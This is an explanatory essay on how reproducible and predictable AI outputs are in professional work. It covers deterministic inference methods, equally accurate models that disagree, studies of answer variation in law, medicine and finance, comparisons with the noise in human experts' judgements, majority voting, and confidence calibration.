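Thinking Machines Lab's fix, batch-invariant computation, does every sum in the same order whatever the batch size. This is slower, because the software can no longer choose the quickest way to divide the work. In the company's own test with a smaller model, 1,000 replies took 26 seconds normally, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix, and 42 seconds with an improved one.

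Other engineers have since made the method faster. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reports an average slowdown of about 34 per cent when SGLang, an open-source program for running language models, uses it. LMSYS still recommends the deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. The slowdown can be much larger. Zhao and colleagues found that a single step, which generates one token for each of 32 requests, took 19.4 milliseconds with ordinary programs and 88.4 with batch-invariant ones.

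Two projects from 2026 try to get the same result with less overhead. LLM-42, from Gond and colleagues at Microsoft Research and the University of Washington, lets the server generate text by the usual fast method and checks it afterwards. After every few dozen tokens, it recomputes them in a pass of fixed size, which keeps the order of addition fixed too. It keeps the tokens up to the first mismatch, replaces the mismatched one, discards the rest and continues from there. The user sees only checked text. In one test, more than half of the requests needed no correction.

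An operator can also switch LLM-42 on for a single request. In a test with eleven simultaneous requests, only one of which had to be deterministic, the batch-invariant mode slowed every request, reducing throughput from 931 tokens per second to 415. With LLM-42, throughput was 911 tokens per second. A provider could therefore offer repeatable answers to an accountant with little slowdown for users who don't need them.

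Most ordinary GPU programs process a request the same way wherever it sits in a batch, as long as the batch size stays the same. CoRun, from Zhao and colleagues, uses this property by processing each prompt separately and then, while generating the replies, filling every batch to a fixed size with dummy entries. This cut the step from 88.4 milliseconds to 32.6. The dummy entries waste a lot of computation when the server has few requests, and with a single active request CoRun became slower than batch invariance once the fixed size exceeded 64. CoRun is intended for large jobs that keep the machine full.

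The teams reach different conclusions about LLM-42's speed when every request must be deterministic. Gond and colleagues found it faster than SGLang's deterministic mode in seven of eight workloads and 6 per cent slower in the other. Zhao and colleagues found it slower than batch invariance. The models they tested may explain some of the difference. Gond and colleagues used one with 8 billion parameters. Zhao and colleagues found that LLM-42 discarded 18 per cent of tokens on a model of that size, but 45 per cent on a larger one that activates only some of its parameters for each token.

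For someone who must answer for a result years later, the limits of the guarantee matter more than the speed. With CoRun, the same prompt and seed produce the same text, whatever other requests the server is handling. This is guaranteed only if the model, settings, number format, hardware and software, including low-level programs, stay the same and the work is divided among the GPUs in the same way. If an engineer runs a calculation in 2026 and a court reviews it in 2029, her provider may have replaced the machines and updated the software by then, and an honest rerun could give a different text.

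The evidence for the promise is also weaker than its wording suggests. Zhao and colleagues tested 32 prompts on each of three models and generated at most eight tokens per prompt, whereas the Feynman replies first diverged at the 103rd token. But they also checked that the probabilities of the chosen tokens matched exactly, a comparison that can reveal a rounding difference long before it changes a word. For longer texts, they offer a proof that assumes each component behaves as it did in tests.

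Higher precision reduces some of the variation that a fixed order does not address. Yuan and colleagues built LayerCast, which stores the model's parameters in 16 bits but calculates in 32. Fewer than 3.4 per cent of its texts diverged when they changed the batch size and the GPUs. LayerCast does not guarantee identical outputs on any machine, but it covers changes of hardware that CoRun excludes. A professional who needs to reproduce her results on different equipment would want both, and should keep a copy of the original output in case the results still differ.

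### Equally accurate models that disagree

Training also involves chance. The computer usually starts from random parameters and shuffles the examples, so training twice on the same data produces two different models. They may be equally accurate overall and still disagree about a particular patient.

The statistician Leo Breiman described this in 2001 as the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. Later researchers defined a Rashomon set, which contains every model whose error is within some margin $\epsilon$ of the best:

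$$R_\epsilon = \{ f : L(f) \le L^* + \epsilon \},$$

where $L(f)$ is the error of model $f$ and $L^*$ is the lowest error. In 2020 Marx and colleagues gave the name predictive multiplicity to disagreement within such a set about individual cases. They measured it by ambiguity, the share of cases on which at least two of the models differ. Another name for the underlying problem is underspecification, because the data and the accuracy target do not specify which model to use. In industry, according to *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026), people speak of "churn" when a new model changes predictions without improving them.

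Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, measured the problem in medicine. They trained 1,500 models, in groups of 50, on blood-cell images, abdominal CT scans, breast ultrasounds, retinal scans and chest X-rays. The models in each group differed only in the seed that set the starting values of their last layer. In the main experiments, all but two models had accuracies statistically indistinguishable from the best in their group. Yet the 50 models in a group did not all agree on every image. The share of images with some disagreement ranged from 1.2 per cent, for one design on blood cells, to 50 per cent, for another on breast ultrasounds.

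The 50 per cent figure counts an image as unstable if even one of the 50 models gave a different answer from the rest. When exactly one does, two models picked at random still agree 96 per cent of the time. The breast ultrasound test also had only 156 images, so models could differ in accuracy by as much as 16 percentage points without the difference being statistically significant, and some of the "equally valid" models may have been worse. A stricter, case-by-case comparison separated more of them. For one design on the CT scans, only 6 of the other 49 models remained indistinguishable from the best. Even so, a hospital with only 156 test images must choose a model without being able to tell which candidate is better.

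A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Lockfisch and colleagues also cite a result that two independently trained copies of such a model disagree about as often as each is wrong. If the model is 95 per cent accurate, retraining it would change its answer for roughly one patient in twenty.

The source of the randomness affects how much the models differ. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 models and varied one source of chance at a time: the starting parameters, the order of the examples, or dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. Varying the starting parameters often led to fewer near-best models but more disagreement among them. Models that gave the same answer also often differed in which input features seemed to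 matter most. This is only indirect evidence of how a model works, but it suggests that two copies of a system can reach the same diagnosis on different grounds, which would make it harder for a doctor to give "the" reason for it.

Repeating a query does not reveal any of this. Lockfisch and colleagues trained under deterministic conditions, so anyone with the same equipment and seeds should be able to rebuild their models exactly. A user who runs one of these models twice on the same scan can get the same diagnosis both times and never learn that another seed would have produced a different one. *Observational Multiplicity* (2025) examines whether choosing one model by a fixed procedure resolves the disagreement or only hides it. Such a procedure hides the disagreement from the person affected. April, the applicant in Baum and colleagues' hiring example, hears that an accredited system ranked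 her too low, though a system with the same accreditation and another seed might have put her in the top three.

Lockfisch and colleagues cite the philosophers Creel and Hellman, who hold that an isolated arbitrary decision is not in itself morally wrong unless the person has some further right to a non-arbitrary one. Lockfisch and colleagues think patients have such a right. They recommend running several models, accepting an answer only when all of them agree, and sending the remaining cases to a doctor. In their tests this usually made the answers more stable and more accurate, but fewer cases got an answer. It did not catch errors that the models shared, and every model got some of the same chest X-rays wrong.

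### The case against determinism

Joshi and colleagues, writing in January 2026, reject the whole effort to make language models deterministic. They argue that a language model defines a probability for every possible answer to a question, and that anyone who sees only the top answer learns nothing about the rest. Suppose the model gives one reading of a contract a probability of 51 per cent and the opposite reading 49 per cent. Greedy decoding on a deterministic server would return the first reading every time, and a lawyer would never learn that the second was almost as probable.

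The argument is strongest for rare failures. If a model gives dangerous advice in one per cent of its sampled replies, a tester who looks at one reply has a 99 per cent chance of missing the problem. If she looks at 300 independent replies, her chance of missing it falls to about 5 per cent ($0.99^{300} \approx 0.049$).

Their experiments support a narrower conclusion than their title, which says that deterministic inference "kills". In one, they tested 17 models on standard language tasks and then on reworded versions, and calculated how much of the original accuracy remained. For Anthropic's Claude, 79 to 82 per cent remained with greedy decoding and 85 to 91 per cent with sampling. But the greedy score came from a single answer, while the sampled score came from a majority vote over ten. A majority vote can improve accuracy by itself, so the comparison does not separate the effect of randomness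 from the effect of asking ten times.

The ten answers could also have come from a deterministic server. SGLang accepts a seed with each request. It uses the seed to compute a random-looking number for every token, adds that number to the token's score, and picks the token with the highest total. Different seeds give different answers, in proportion to the model's probabilities, and repeating a request with the same seed gives the same answer every time. A tester can draw 300 replies this way, find the three dangerous ones, and give a colleague the seeds that reproduce them.

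The variation that engineers want to remove is also not a good measure of the model's uncertainty. At temperature zero, the model will usually choose a token with a 60 per cent probability over one with 40 per cent on every run, although its uncertainty is quite high. But a change in server load may reverse the order of two tokens at 50.0 and 49.9 per cent. Joshi and colleagues draw much the same distinction. They want the distribution of answers to stay stable and the variation in it to come from the model, not from "uncontrolled numeric noise". They also accept deterministic modes for debugging, for regression tests (which check that an update has not broken anything) and for some scientific audits.

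Their main objection is to judging a model by one greedy answer, and they are right about that. A professional who wants to know how strongly a model favors an answer should look at many samples or at the probabilities. A deterministic server makes both easier to trust because it removes variation unrelated to her question.

### What an auditor can do with it

An auditor who has the prompt, the seed, the settings and the same deterministic system can regenerate the expert's output and compare it with the report. If Copilot had been such a system and Ranson had kept these records, the trustee's lawyers could have checked whether Copilot produced the figure he attributed to it. A mismatch would have meant that someone had copied the figure wrongly, left out part of the prompt or altered the result.

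She can also run controlled experiments by changing one detail of April's application. If the ranking changes on a deterministic system, that detail caused it, whereas on a nondeterministic system she would have to run both versions many times to rule out chance. The finding still applies only to the application she tested, and in a near-tie even an irrelevant change could alter the ranking.

Selective reporting can go undetected even when a result replays perfectly. An expert could try fifty seeds, pick the one with the highest damages and submit it with complete records. The auditor would reproduce that figure exactly and might never learn of the other forty-nine seeds. She needs to run other seeds herself or insist that the expert commit to a seed before seeing any results.

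Seeds help less when the system uses external sources. Hydari and Iqbal point out that a seed cannot keep a web page or database row from changing, or prevent a connection from timing out. Copilot may have searched the web for the fund's returns and found different pages each time, in which case no setting on Microsoft's servers would have made the three figures agree. To replay such a run, an auditor needs a record of everything the system retrieved as well as everything the expert typed.

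## Variation measured in professional work

A complete record lets an auditor reproduce one run, but it doesn't show how likely another run was to reach a different conclusion. Researchers have measured this by asking a system the same professional question several times. The conclusions range from always the same to roughly as variable as coin tosses, depending on the model and how evenly balanced the question is.

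### The same question again

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, chose 500 hard cases, in each of which a panel of three US federal appeals judges had split two to one. OpenAI's o1 model condensed each case into five paragraphs, with the facts, the best arguments for each side and new names for the parties. They then asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 which party should win. They put each question to each model 20 times at temperature zero, and called a model unstable on a question if its 20 answers were not all the same. Claude 3.5 was unstable on 10.6 per cent of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0 per cent and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4 per cent.

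Fewer runs would have produced lower percentages. If a model picks the less favoured party in 5 per cent of its replies, 20 runs have about a 64 per cent chance of including at least one such reply ($1 - 0.95^{20}$), but any two runs would conflict less than 10 per cent of the time. The chance that two runs conflict matters to a lawyer who asks a question once and whose opponent then asks the same question. Among questions that received mixed answers, the share of possible pairs that conflict ranges from 10 per cent, when the 20 answers split 19 to 1, to 53 per cent, when they split 10 to 10. Two runs would therefore conflict on between 1 and 6 per cent of all the questions tested for Claude 3.5, 4 and 23 per cent for GPT-4o, and 5 and 27 per cent for Gemini 1.5.

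A legal expert read pairs of answers in which the same model had picked opposite winners, and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The answers differed only in how much weight they gave the same arguments. In a free-speech case, for example, the result depended on whether a restriction went further than necessary, and the models' answers differed on that point. A lawyer who saw only one of these answers would have found no mistake to warn her that the model was inconsistent. However, all the models in this study date from 2024, and judges had also disagreed on the questions.

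Recent medical studies ignore differences in wording and count only changes in the advice. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026) put 150 patients' questions about breathing problems to ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 in July 2026, and again about ten days later. They used the public websites, so they could not see or control the temperature. Respiratory physicians then compared each pair of answers and judged whether the difference would have changed what a patient did. The advice changed in a way that mattered on 9 of the 150 questions for ChatGPT, 16 for Gemini and 23 for Grok. Some of these changes may come from updates the companies made between the two rounds, in which case the study measured reproducibility rather than repeatability.

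Two dangerous answers counted as consistent if they gave the same advice. In the first round, ChatGPT's advice was not urgent enough on 8 per cent of the high-risk questions, which described emergencies, compared with 16 per cent for Gemini and 22 per cent for Grok. A smaller test, *Large language models for late-life depression*, compared 30 pairs of answers per model. The advice was consistent in 27 pairs for ChatGPT, 25 for Gemini and 22 for the Chinese chatbot Doubao. In four of Doubao's pairs, the answers differed greatly on how urgently the person should get care.

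*A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility* (Shyr, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger test of language models. The researchers ran GPT-4, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.2-1B on 518 medical exam questions and the cases of 90 real patients with rare diseases, 100 times for each of five prompts, at a temperature of 0.5. To measure agreement, they converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and calculated how similar the lists were. This method can't show how many diagnoses changed, because two long answers may have nearly everything in common except the name of the disease. They also found that repeatability did not correlate with diagnostic accuracy, so a doctor can't take a consistent answer as a sign of a correct one.

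In the finance study *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, Liu (2026) gave AI agents 700 months of simulated investment returns and eight possible predictors. Each agent had to build a forecasting model and say whether it would beat a forecast based on the historical average. Because the data were simulated, Liu knew whether any of the predictors was real. The agents ran on Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra at high reasoning settings, and on the older open model Qwen3-32B. Liu ran the agents three times on 40 of the data sets. Two runs on the same data reached different conclusions 12 per cent of the time for Opus, 15 per cent for Sol and 20 per cent for Terra. Qwen3-32B was much less consistent. When the data contained a real predictor, its three runs all agreed on only 15 per cent of the data sets, less than the 25 per cent expected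 from three coin tosses.

Output on more routine financial work can vary less, although this depends on the model and the task. *LLM Output Drift* (2025) reports 16 runs per condition on tasks typical of a regulated firm. At temperature zero, two small models (Granite-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B) gave consistent output in every run, while the larger GPT-OSS-120B did so in only 12.5 per cent of runs. Database queries stayed stable even at a temperature of 0.2, but answers that drew on retrieved documents drifted. The study's checks use a 5 per cent threshold for a material difference in a figure, under which Schopf's three Copilot figures would have counted as the same.

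Social scientists use language models to code texts, for instance to label thousands of speeches by topic, and then run statistics on the labels. In 2024 Barrie, Palmer and Spirling repeated the same labelling tasks with the same model over several months. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (Timoneda and Vallejo Vera, 2026) reports that the labels varied enough to affect the statistical results and their significance. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera are less worried about repeated runs. In their own test on political advertising, Gemma 4 performed very consistently but not very well, with F1 scores of 0.5128, 0.5124 and 0.5144 in three runs. An F1 score of 1 means that the model found every text in a category and mislabelled none. They also warn that individual labels can change even when the scores are nearly identical, and that a few changed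 labels on influential texts can alter a study's conclusion.

Variation between runs may be concentrated in a few questions. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) reports 30 runs of GPT-5 on eight questions about each of two cancer-research papers. Overall stability was 92.3 per cent, but all the variation was in five of the sixteen answers. A researcher who knew only the average would trust those five too much and the other eleven too little.

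### The question in other words

Colleagues checking each other's results rarely phrase a question the same way. Liu tested how much one extra sentence in the instructions could change a model's results. One version added that earlier research pointed to a real signal, another added that forecasting was very unlikely to work, and a third added nothing. Opus reported a winning forecast on 32 per cent of the data sets with the discouraging sentence, 46 per cent with no added sentence and 61 per cent with the encouraging one. In the same order, the figures were 19, 38 and 59 per cent for Sol, and 34, 68 and 87 per cent for Terra.

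These shifts are larger than the differences between repeated runs, but the added sentences contained evidence. A sensible human analyst would also need less proof from the data if earlier research had found the same thing. A fund manager should still worry that the encouraging sentence led to more positive conclusions even when there was no signal, because a prompt that expresses her hopes may produce a finding that the data don't support.

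Part of the problem was that the neutral instructions didn't specify how much evidence was enough. When Liu told the agents to report success only if the result was significant at the 5 per cent level, taking into account everything they had tried, false alarms became rare. The rate fell from 34 per cent to 3 for Opus, from 41 to 1 for Terra, and from 20 to 0 for Sol. But the agents also missed more real signals. The share of the strongest signals they found fell from 74 per cent to 45 for Opus and from 59 to 6 for Sol. A professional can make a system stricter by stating her standard of proof, but she can't tell in advance how many more real signals it will miss.

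How a user divides up a task can also affect the results. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) reports a data analysis that language models performed ten times under each of several setups. Most runs found no significant effect, which matched a human analysis. When the prompt divided the work into several steps, no run found a significant effect, but when a single prompt asked for everything at once, a few runs produced results that could have led a researcher to report one.

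In law, one experiment found no effect of wording. For *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 the case file for a fictional car accident that left a passenger badly injured. The court had set her damages for pain and similar losses at $750,000. Kansas capped such damages at $250,000 and Nebraska did not, and the model had to decide which state's law applied. The eight versions of the case varied the location of the accident, the court that heard the case and which party seemed more sympathetic. Posner and Saran ran each version 25 times at a temperature of 1, the only setting available. GPT-5 chose the legally correct state in all 200 runs. It did so again when they told it that it was part of an experiment and instructed it to consider sympathy directly.

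This experiment was designed so that the law pointed to one answer, while every question in Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's set had divided a panel of judges. GPT-5 is also a newer model, so the two studies can't show how much of the improvement comes from the model and how much from the easier question.

### Human experts vary too

In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein argue that professional judgement varies far more than most people think. According to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*, two of them had underwriters at an insurance company set prices for identical policies. The median difference between two underwriters' prices was 55 per cent of their average, which is the difference between premiums of $10,000 and $17,600. For claims adjusters assessing identical claims, the median difference was 43 per cent. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein also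 asked 828 senior executives in various industries how much variation they expected in expert judgements, and the median answer was 10 per cent.

The differences among underwriters are more like differences between models than between repeated runs of one model. In research closer to a rerun, 49 pathologists from eight US states examined the same 60 breast biopsies twice, at least nine months apart. They repeated their first diagnosis for 92 per cent of invasive cancers, but for only 53 per cent of cases of atypia, in which cells look abnormal but are not cancerous. Two different pathologists agreed on atypia 43 per cent of the time. So most of the disagreement about atypia would remain even if one pathologist read every slide.

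Posner and Saran's experiment can be compared directly with an earlier study in which 61 US federal judges decided the same accident case. Of those judges, 52 per cent followed the law as the experiment defined it. The results for the eight versions of the case imply that two judges given identical papers would have disagreed about a third of the time.

| Task | Who or what answered | Chance that two answers conflict |
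|---|---|---|
| Split appeals, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme | Claude 3.5 | 1–6% |
| | GPT-4o | 4–23% |
| | Gemini 1.5 | 5–27% |
| Accident case, Posner and Saran | GPT-5 | 0% |
| | Two federal judges | about 33% |
| Respiratory advice, Xiao and colleagues | ChatGPT-5.5 | 6% |
| | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 11% |
| | Grok 4.1 | 15% |
| Forecasting returns, Liu | Claude Opus 5.5 | 12% |
| | GPT-6.1 Sol | 15% |
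| | GPT-6.1 Terra | 20% |
| Breast biopsies | One pathologist, invasive cancer | 8% |
| | One pathologist, atypia | 47% |

The tasks differ in difficulty, so only the accident case compares people and a machine fairly, and even there the judges may have been less erratic than they look. They had 50 minutes and no clerks. Posner and Saran also think that the South Dakota test, used in half of the versions, gives a judge real discretion. Many judges seem to have used it to avoid applying the cap to an injured woman. Only 31 per cent of the judges applied the cap, although the law as the experiment defined it required the cap in 46 per cent of their cases.

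Barrie, Palmer and Spirling also compared language models with human crowd workers. The models' labels varied more from run to run than the workers' labels, except those from a Llama model run on the researchers' own computers, which varied less. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera object that the study compared several models with only one pool of workers. Nobody knows how much the human labels would vary if researchers hired and trained a new group every month.

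### Does human inconsistency excuse the machine?

Surgeons act on pathologists' reports, and insurers act on their underwriters' prices. If professionals could rely only on results that are the same every time, surgeons could rarely rely on a diagnosis of atypia. So it seems unfair to reject a machine for a degree of variation that people accept in one another, especially if the machine varies less.

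This objection refutes the view that all variation rules out reliance, but it doesn't justify relying on a system that varies on a task where competent people don't. Two accountants calculating the growth of Owen Weber's hypothetical $250,000 from the fund's published returns should agree to the cent, so the inconsistency of underwriters doesn't excuse Copilot's three different figures.

Critics of the comparison also reply that a person can be questioned. Shyr and colleagues grant that doctors often reach different conclusions, but note that doctors can explain their reasoning and put the differences in context. A language model can also give reasons, but these may change from run to run. In *The Stability Trap* (2026), models that checked whether instructions had been followed gave the same verdict more than 99 per cent of the time across repeated runs, but their reasoning differed considerably.

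People's explanations are not always accurate either. Posner and Saran remark that judges often leave their real reasons out of their opinions. In *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency* (2026), human experts and language models both made decisions about disability benefits that fit poorly with their own ratings of how well the person functioned. The models rated their own intellectual humility much higher than the experts rated theirs, but this did not make the models' decisions more coherent.

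Questioning a person is still useful because she commits herself to her answer. If an expert witness gives a reason under oath, a lawyer can apply it to another case and make her accept the consequence or abandon the reason. The lawyer could put the same two cases to a model, even a hundred times, but a contradiction would not embarrass anyone unless a person had adopted the model's reasoning as her own.

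Memory is a weaker reason to favour people. A pathologist who remembers a slide will give the same diagnosis next week, but only because she is repeating herself. After nine months, the pathologists often disagreed with their earlier readings. A saved chat log is also better than human memory for reconstructing what happened. In the Weber case, Ranson could not remember what he had asked.

People can also be held responsible for how they decide. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme compare language models to James Shull, a Virginia judge who settled a child custody dispute by tossing a coin. The state's supreme court removed him from office. Appeals judges who disagree with each other keep their jobs, because each of them has weighed the case. The comparison with Shull is not quite fair, since each of the model's answers did weigh the arguments, and Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's own expert found the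 analysis sound. But it partly holds, because two runs may differ for reasons unrelated to the merits of the case, such as the number of other requests on the server.

Unlike a model, Shull could lose his job over this. But a lawyer who signs a brief takes responsibility for it whatever tool she used. This difference in accountability is therefore a good reason to require a person to take responsibility for the result, but not to ban every tool whose output varies.

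The strongest remaining reply is that people's errors are more familiar. Doctors can know that atypia is hard to diagnose consistently, and a surgeon can ask for a second opinion before operating. It was much harder to predict which questions the language models would answer inconsistently. Of Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's 500 questions, only 24 were unstable for all three models, and the correlations between the models' stability were below 0.2. A lawyer who knew which questions GPT-4o answered inconsistently could therefore infer little about Claude or Gemini.

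But experience alone doesn't make errors familiar. The executives who guessed 10 per cent had spent years around expert judgement. Doctors know how unreliable diagnoses of atypia are because researchers measured it. Researchers could also measure a language model's reliability, but its provider may replace the model before they finish.

### Averaging and voting

If single answers vary, an obvious remedy is to ask many times and combine the results. For numbers, this means taking the average. Suppose that the true value is $v$ and that run $i$ returns

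$$x_i = v + b + e_i,$$

where $b$ is an error that all runs share and $e_i$ is a random error with standard deviation $\sigma$, independent from run to run. The average of $n$ runs then has an expected squared error of

$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

Averaging more runs shrinks the second term but not the first. In the Weber case, $\sigma$ was about $1,400. Averaging a hundred runs would have reduced the random part of Schopf's error to about $140, but his figure would still have been more than $115,000 too high.

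For yes-or-no questions, the usual method is a majority vote. If each run is right with probability $p$, the chance that the majority of an odd number $n$ of independent runs is right is

$$\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}.$$

If the system gets a question right 60 per cent of the time, taking a vote over 25 runs raises its chance of a correct answer to about 85 per cent, but if it gets the question right only 40 per cent of the time, the vote lowers that chance to about 15 per cent. Voting makes the system's most common answer more likely to be chosen, whether or not it is correct.

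Posner and Saran found an extreme example when they tried GPT-4.1 on the accident case. It was right every time in the versions that used South Dakota law and wrong every time in those that used Wyoming law, which applies the law of the place where the accident happened. It seems to have applied the law of the state where both parties lived, regardless of which rule governed the case. A vote over any number of its runs on a Wyoming version would have been unanimous and wrong. The human judges disagreed with one another, which would have alerted a reader that something needed attention.

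Combining repeated runs has had mixed results on real tasks. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) cites work by Wang and Wang in which averaging repeated runs made a model's measurements more consistent. Improving accuracy is harder. *Large language models for post-publication peer review* (2026) compares a single run with the majority vote of ten runs, for 32 combinations of model and prompt on each of two tasks. The majority vote was more accurate in only six combinations on the first task and eight on the second, and the average gain was below 0.3 percentage points. With one of the prompts, Llama 3.3-70B gave the same answers in every run of the second task but was right 31 per cent of the time.

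Voting across different models can be more accurate than voting across repeated runs of one model, because different models may make different mistakes. In *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026), a majority of five runs of one model reached 89.2 per cent agreement on the benchmark, hardly more than three runs did, while five runs spread over different models reached 93.3 per cent.

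Different models can share errors too. The three models Blair-Stanek and Van Durme tested agreed with one another on 70 to 79 per cent of the answers, but with the courts on only 46 to 54 per cent. This may be because the models learned from similar legal texts, or because o1's summaries tilted some of the cases towards the losing side and so misled all three. A lawyer who got the same answer from all three would have much weaker evidence of how a court would decide than of how such models tend to answer.

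A lawyer who uses the majority answer from repeated runs should also record the vote count, because a split of 11 to 9 is worth telling her client about.

Timoneda and Vallejo Vera recommend checking which texts each model gets wrong before combining several models. If the models fail on the same texts, a vote adds almost nothing, and a researcher may as well use the best one. Even a good combination can be biased, so Timoneda and Vallejo Vera also have human experts label a sample of the texts and use those labels to correct the statistical results. The correction removes the bias but makes the estimates less precise.

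## Predictability: foreseeing outputs and errors

Hand-labelling a sample can correct the statistics of a whole study, but it doesn't show which of the remaining labels are wrong. A professional working on a single client's case needs some idea of whether a particular answer is wrong before she acts on it.

Users may also want to foresee the output itself, or whether the system will behave next month as it does now. They may be able to predict any one of these without the others. A lawyer can rarely guess how a chatbot will word a clause, but she may know from experience that it tends to get notice periods wrong. That knowledge stays useful until the provider changes the model or her clients start sending her a different kind of contract.

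### Determinism and prediction

No one can predict a single throw of a fair die, but the number of sixes in many throws is very predictable. In 600 throws the expected number is 100, with a standard deviation of about 9. An insurer could similarly budget for a claims system that errs at random in 2 per cent of cases, without knowing which claims it will get wrong. This kind of predictability doesn't require determinism, but it does little to help a claimant whose case is decided wrongly.

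A fixed program can also be hard to predict. One such program starts with a whole number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats until the result is 1. It takes 10 steps from 26 but 111 steps from 27, reaching values above 9,000 on the way. The rule is fully known and involves no randomness, but someone who had seen only the first calculation would not expect the second.

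If a system is deterministic, a user can predict its answer to a question she has already asked, as long as nothing else changes. She may still have to run the system to learn its answer to a new question, even one that differs by a single digit.

### Where the errors fall

Suppose that two systems each process 1,000 invoices with 90 per cent accuracy, so each makes 100 errors. One gets all 100 handwritten invoices wrong and everything else right. A clerk who checks those 100 catches every error. The other system's errors fall at random, so if the clerk checks 100 invoices she catches only about ten errors. To catch 95 of them she would have to check about 950 invoices.

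The system with scattered errors could still be deterministic. It might make the same 100 mistakes on every run, on invoices with nothing visible in common, and get a perfect score for outcome consistency. A pattern in the errors helps the clerk only if somebody has discovered it and she can recognise the cases that fit it before she knows the right answer.

Partial patterns in the errors also help. If a class of 200 invoices contains 80 of the 100 errors, 100 checks within that class will find about 40, four times as many as 100 random checks would.

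Some current systems seem to have patterns of this sort. Toloka's *Fable 5 reset the leaderboard. The blind spots didn't move* reports a test of 28 models on office tasks in areas such as logistics and bank personnel work. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, correctly filled in 96 per cent of "mechanical" fields, such as dates and amounts, but only 76 per cent of fields that required applying a policy. In a batch with 500 fields of each kind, it would make about 20 mechanical errors and 120 policy errors, so a reviewer who checked only the policy fields would catch six errors out of seven. Policy errors that had a direction usually involved doing too little, such as failing to pass a case to a supervisor, so a reviewer could look especially for missing steps.

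Toloka also found that errors recur. When a model failed a task on some runs and passed it on others, its failures had the same wrong field 74.5 per cent of the time, compared with the 32.4 per cent expected if the failures were independent. Toloka sells evaluations like this one, and outsiders can't easily check the figures because it keeps its tasks private.

### Confidence scores

A system can also help by reporting a confidence level for each answer. These levels are useful to the extent that they correspond to the chance of the answer being right, and researchers measure this relation in several ways.

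Calibration, as before, is the match between stated confidence and the observed rate of success, so about 80 per cent of the answers that a well-calibrated system gives with 80 per cent confidence are right. The usual measure sorts $N$ answers into groups with similar confidence and averages the gaps:

$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\bar{y}_b - \bar{c}_b\right|,$$

where group $b$ contains $n_b$ answers, $\bar{c}_b$ is their average confidence and $\bar{y}_b$ is the share that are right.

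Discrimination is how well confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones. AUROC measures it as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 1 means that every right answer ranks above every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence $c_i$ and outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

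$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2.$$

Lower is better, and a system that always reports 50 per cent gets 0.25. Both calibration and discrimination affect the score.

A system that is right 90 per cent of the time and always reports 90 per cent confidence is perfectly calibrated. Its Brier score is $0.9 \times 0.1^2 + 0.1 \times 0.9^2 = 0.09$, which looks good. But because the reported confidence is the same for every answer, users can't tell from it which answers to check. The table compares this system with two others that are also right in 900 cases out of 1,000.

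| Stated confidence | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score | Checks needed to be sure of finding all 100 errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on every case | 0 | 0.50 | 0.090 | 1,000 |
| 100% on 800 cases (all right), 50% on 200 (half right) | 0 | 0.94 | 0.050 | 200 |
| 99% on every right answer, 95% on every wrong one | 0.104 | 1.00 | 0.090 | 100 |

The system in the last row is badly overconfident, since it reports 95 per cent confidence in answers that are always wrong. Its Brier score is no better than that of the system that always reports 90 per cent. Yet a user who had noticed the pattern could find every error with the fewest possible checks. A professional who wants to know where to look for errors should therefore ask about discrimination, while someone who sets a price or a reserve from the stated percentage needs calibration.

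### The Princeton reliability study

Rabanser and colleagues ran the broadest study of these properties in AI agents. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require searching the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. Earlier researchers had found mistakes in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26.

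Each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. The team also had GPT-4o reword each task in five ways, made the agents' tools fail 20 per cent of the time, and changed details such as date formats. After finishing a task, the agent rated its own confidence from 0 to 100. Better methods of estimating confidence exist, but they need data or access that most customers don't have, so the results show what an ordinary user could get by asking the agent.

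Accuracy rose steeply over the 24 months, while an overall reliability score, which averages consistency, predictability and robustness, rose only a little. This is partly because even weak agents score well on reliability. On Princeton University's tracker, the least accurate agent solves 16.7 per cent of tasks but has a reliability of 0.69, while the best score is 0.87. An agent that nearly always fails is consistent, and it has little accuracy to lose when someone rewords the task. The overall score therefore has less room to rise than accuracy does, and the separate measures are more informative.

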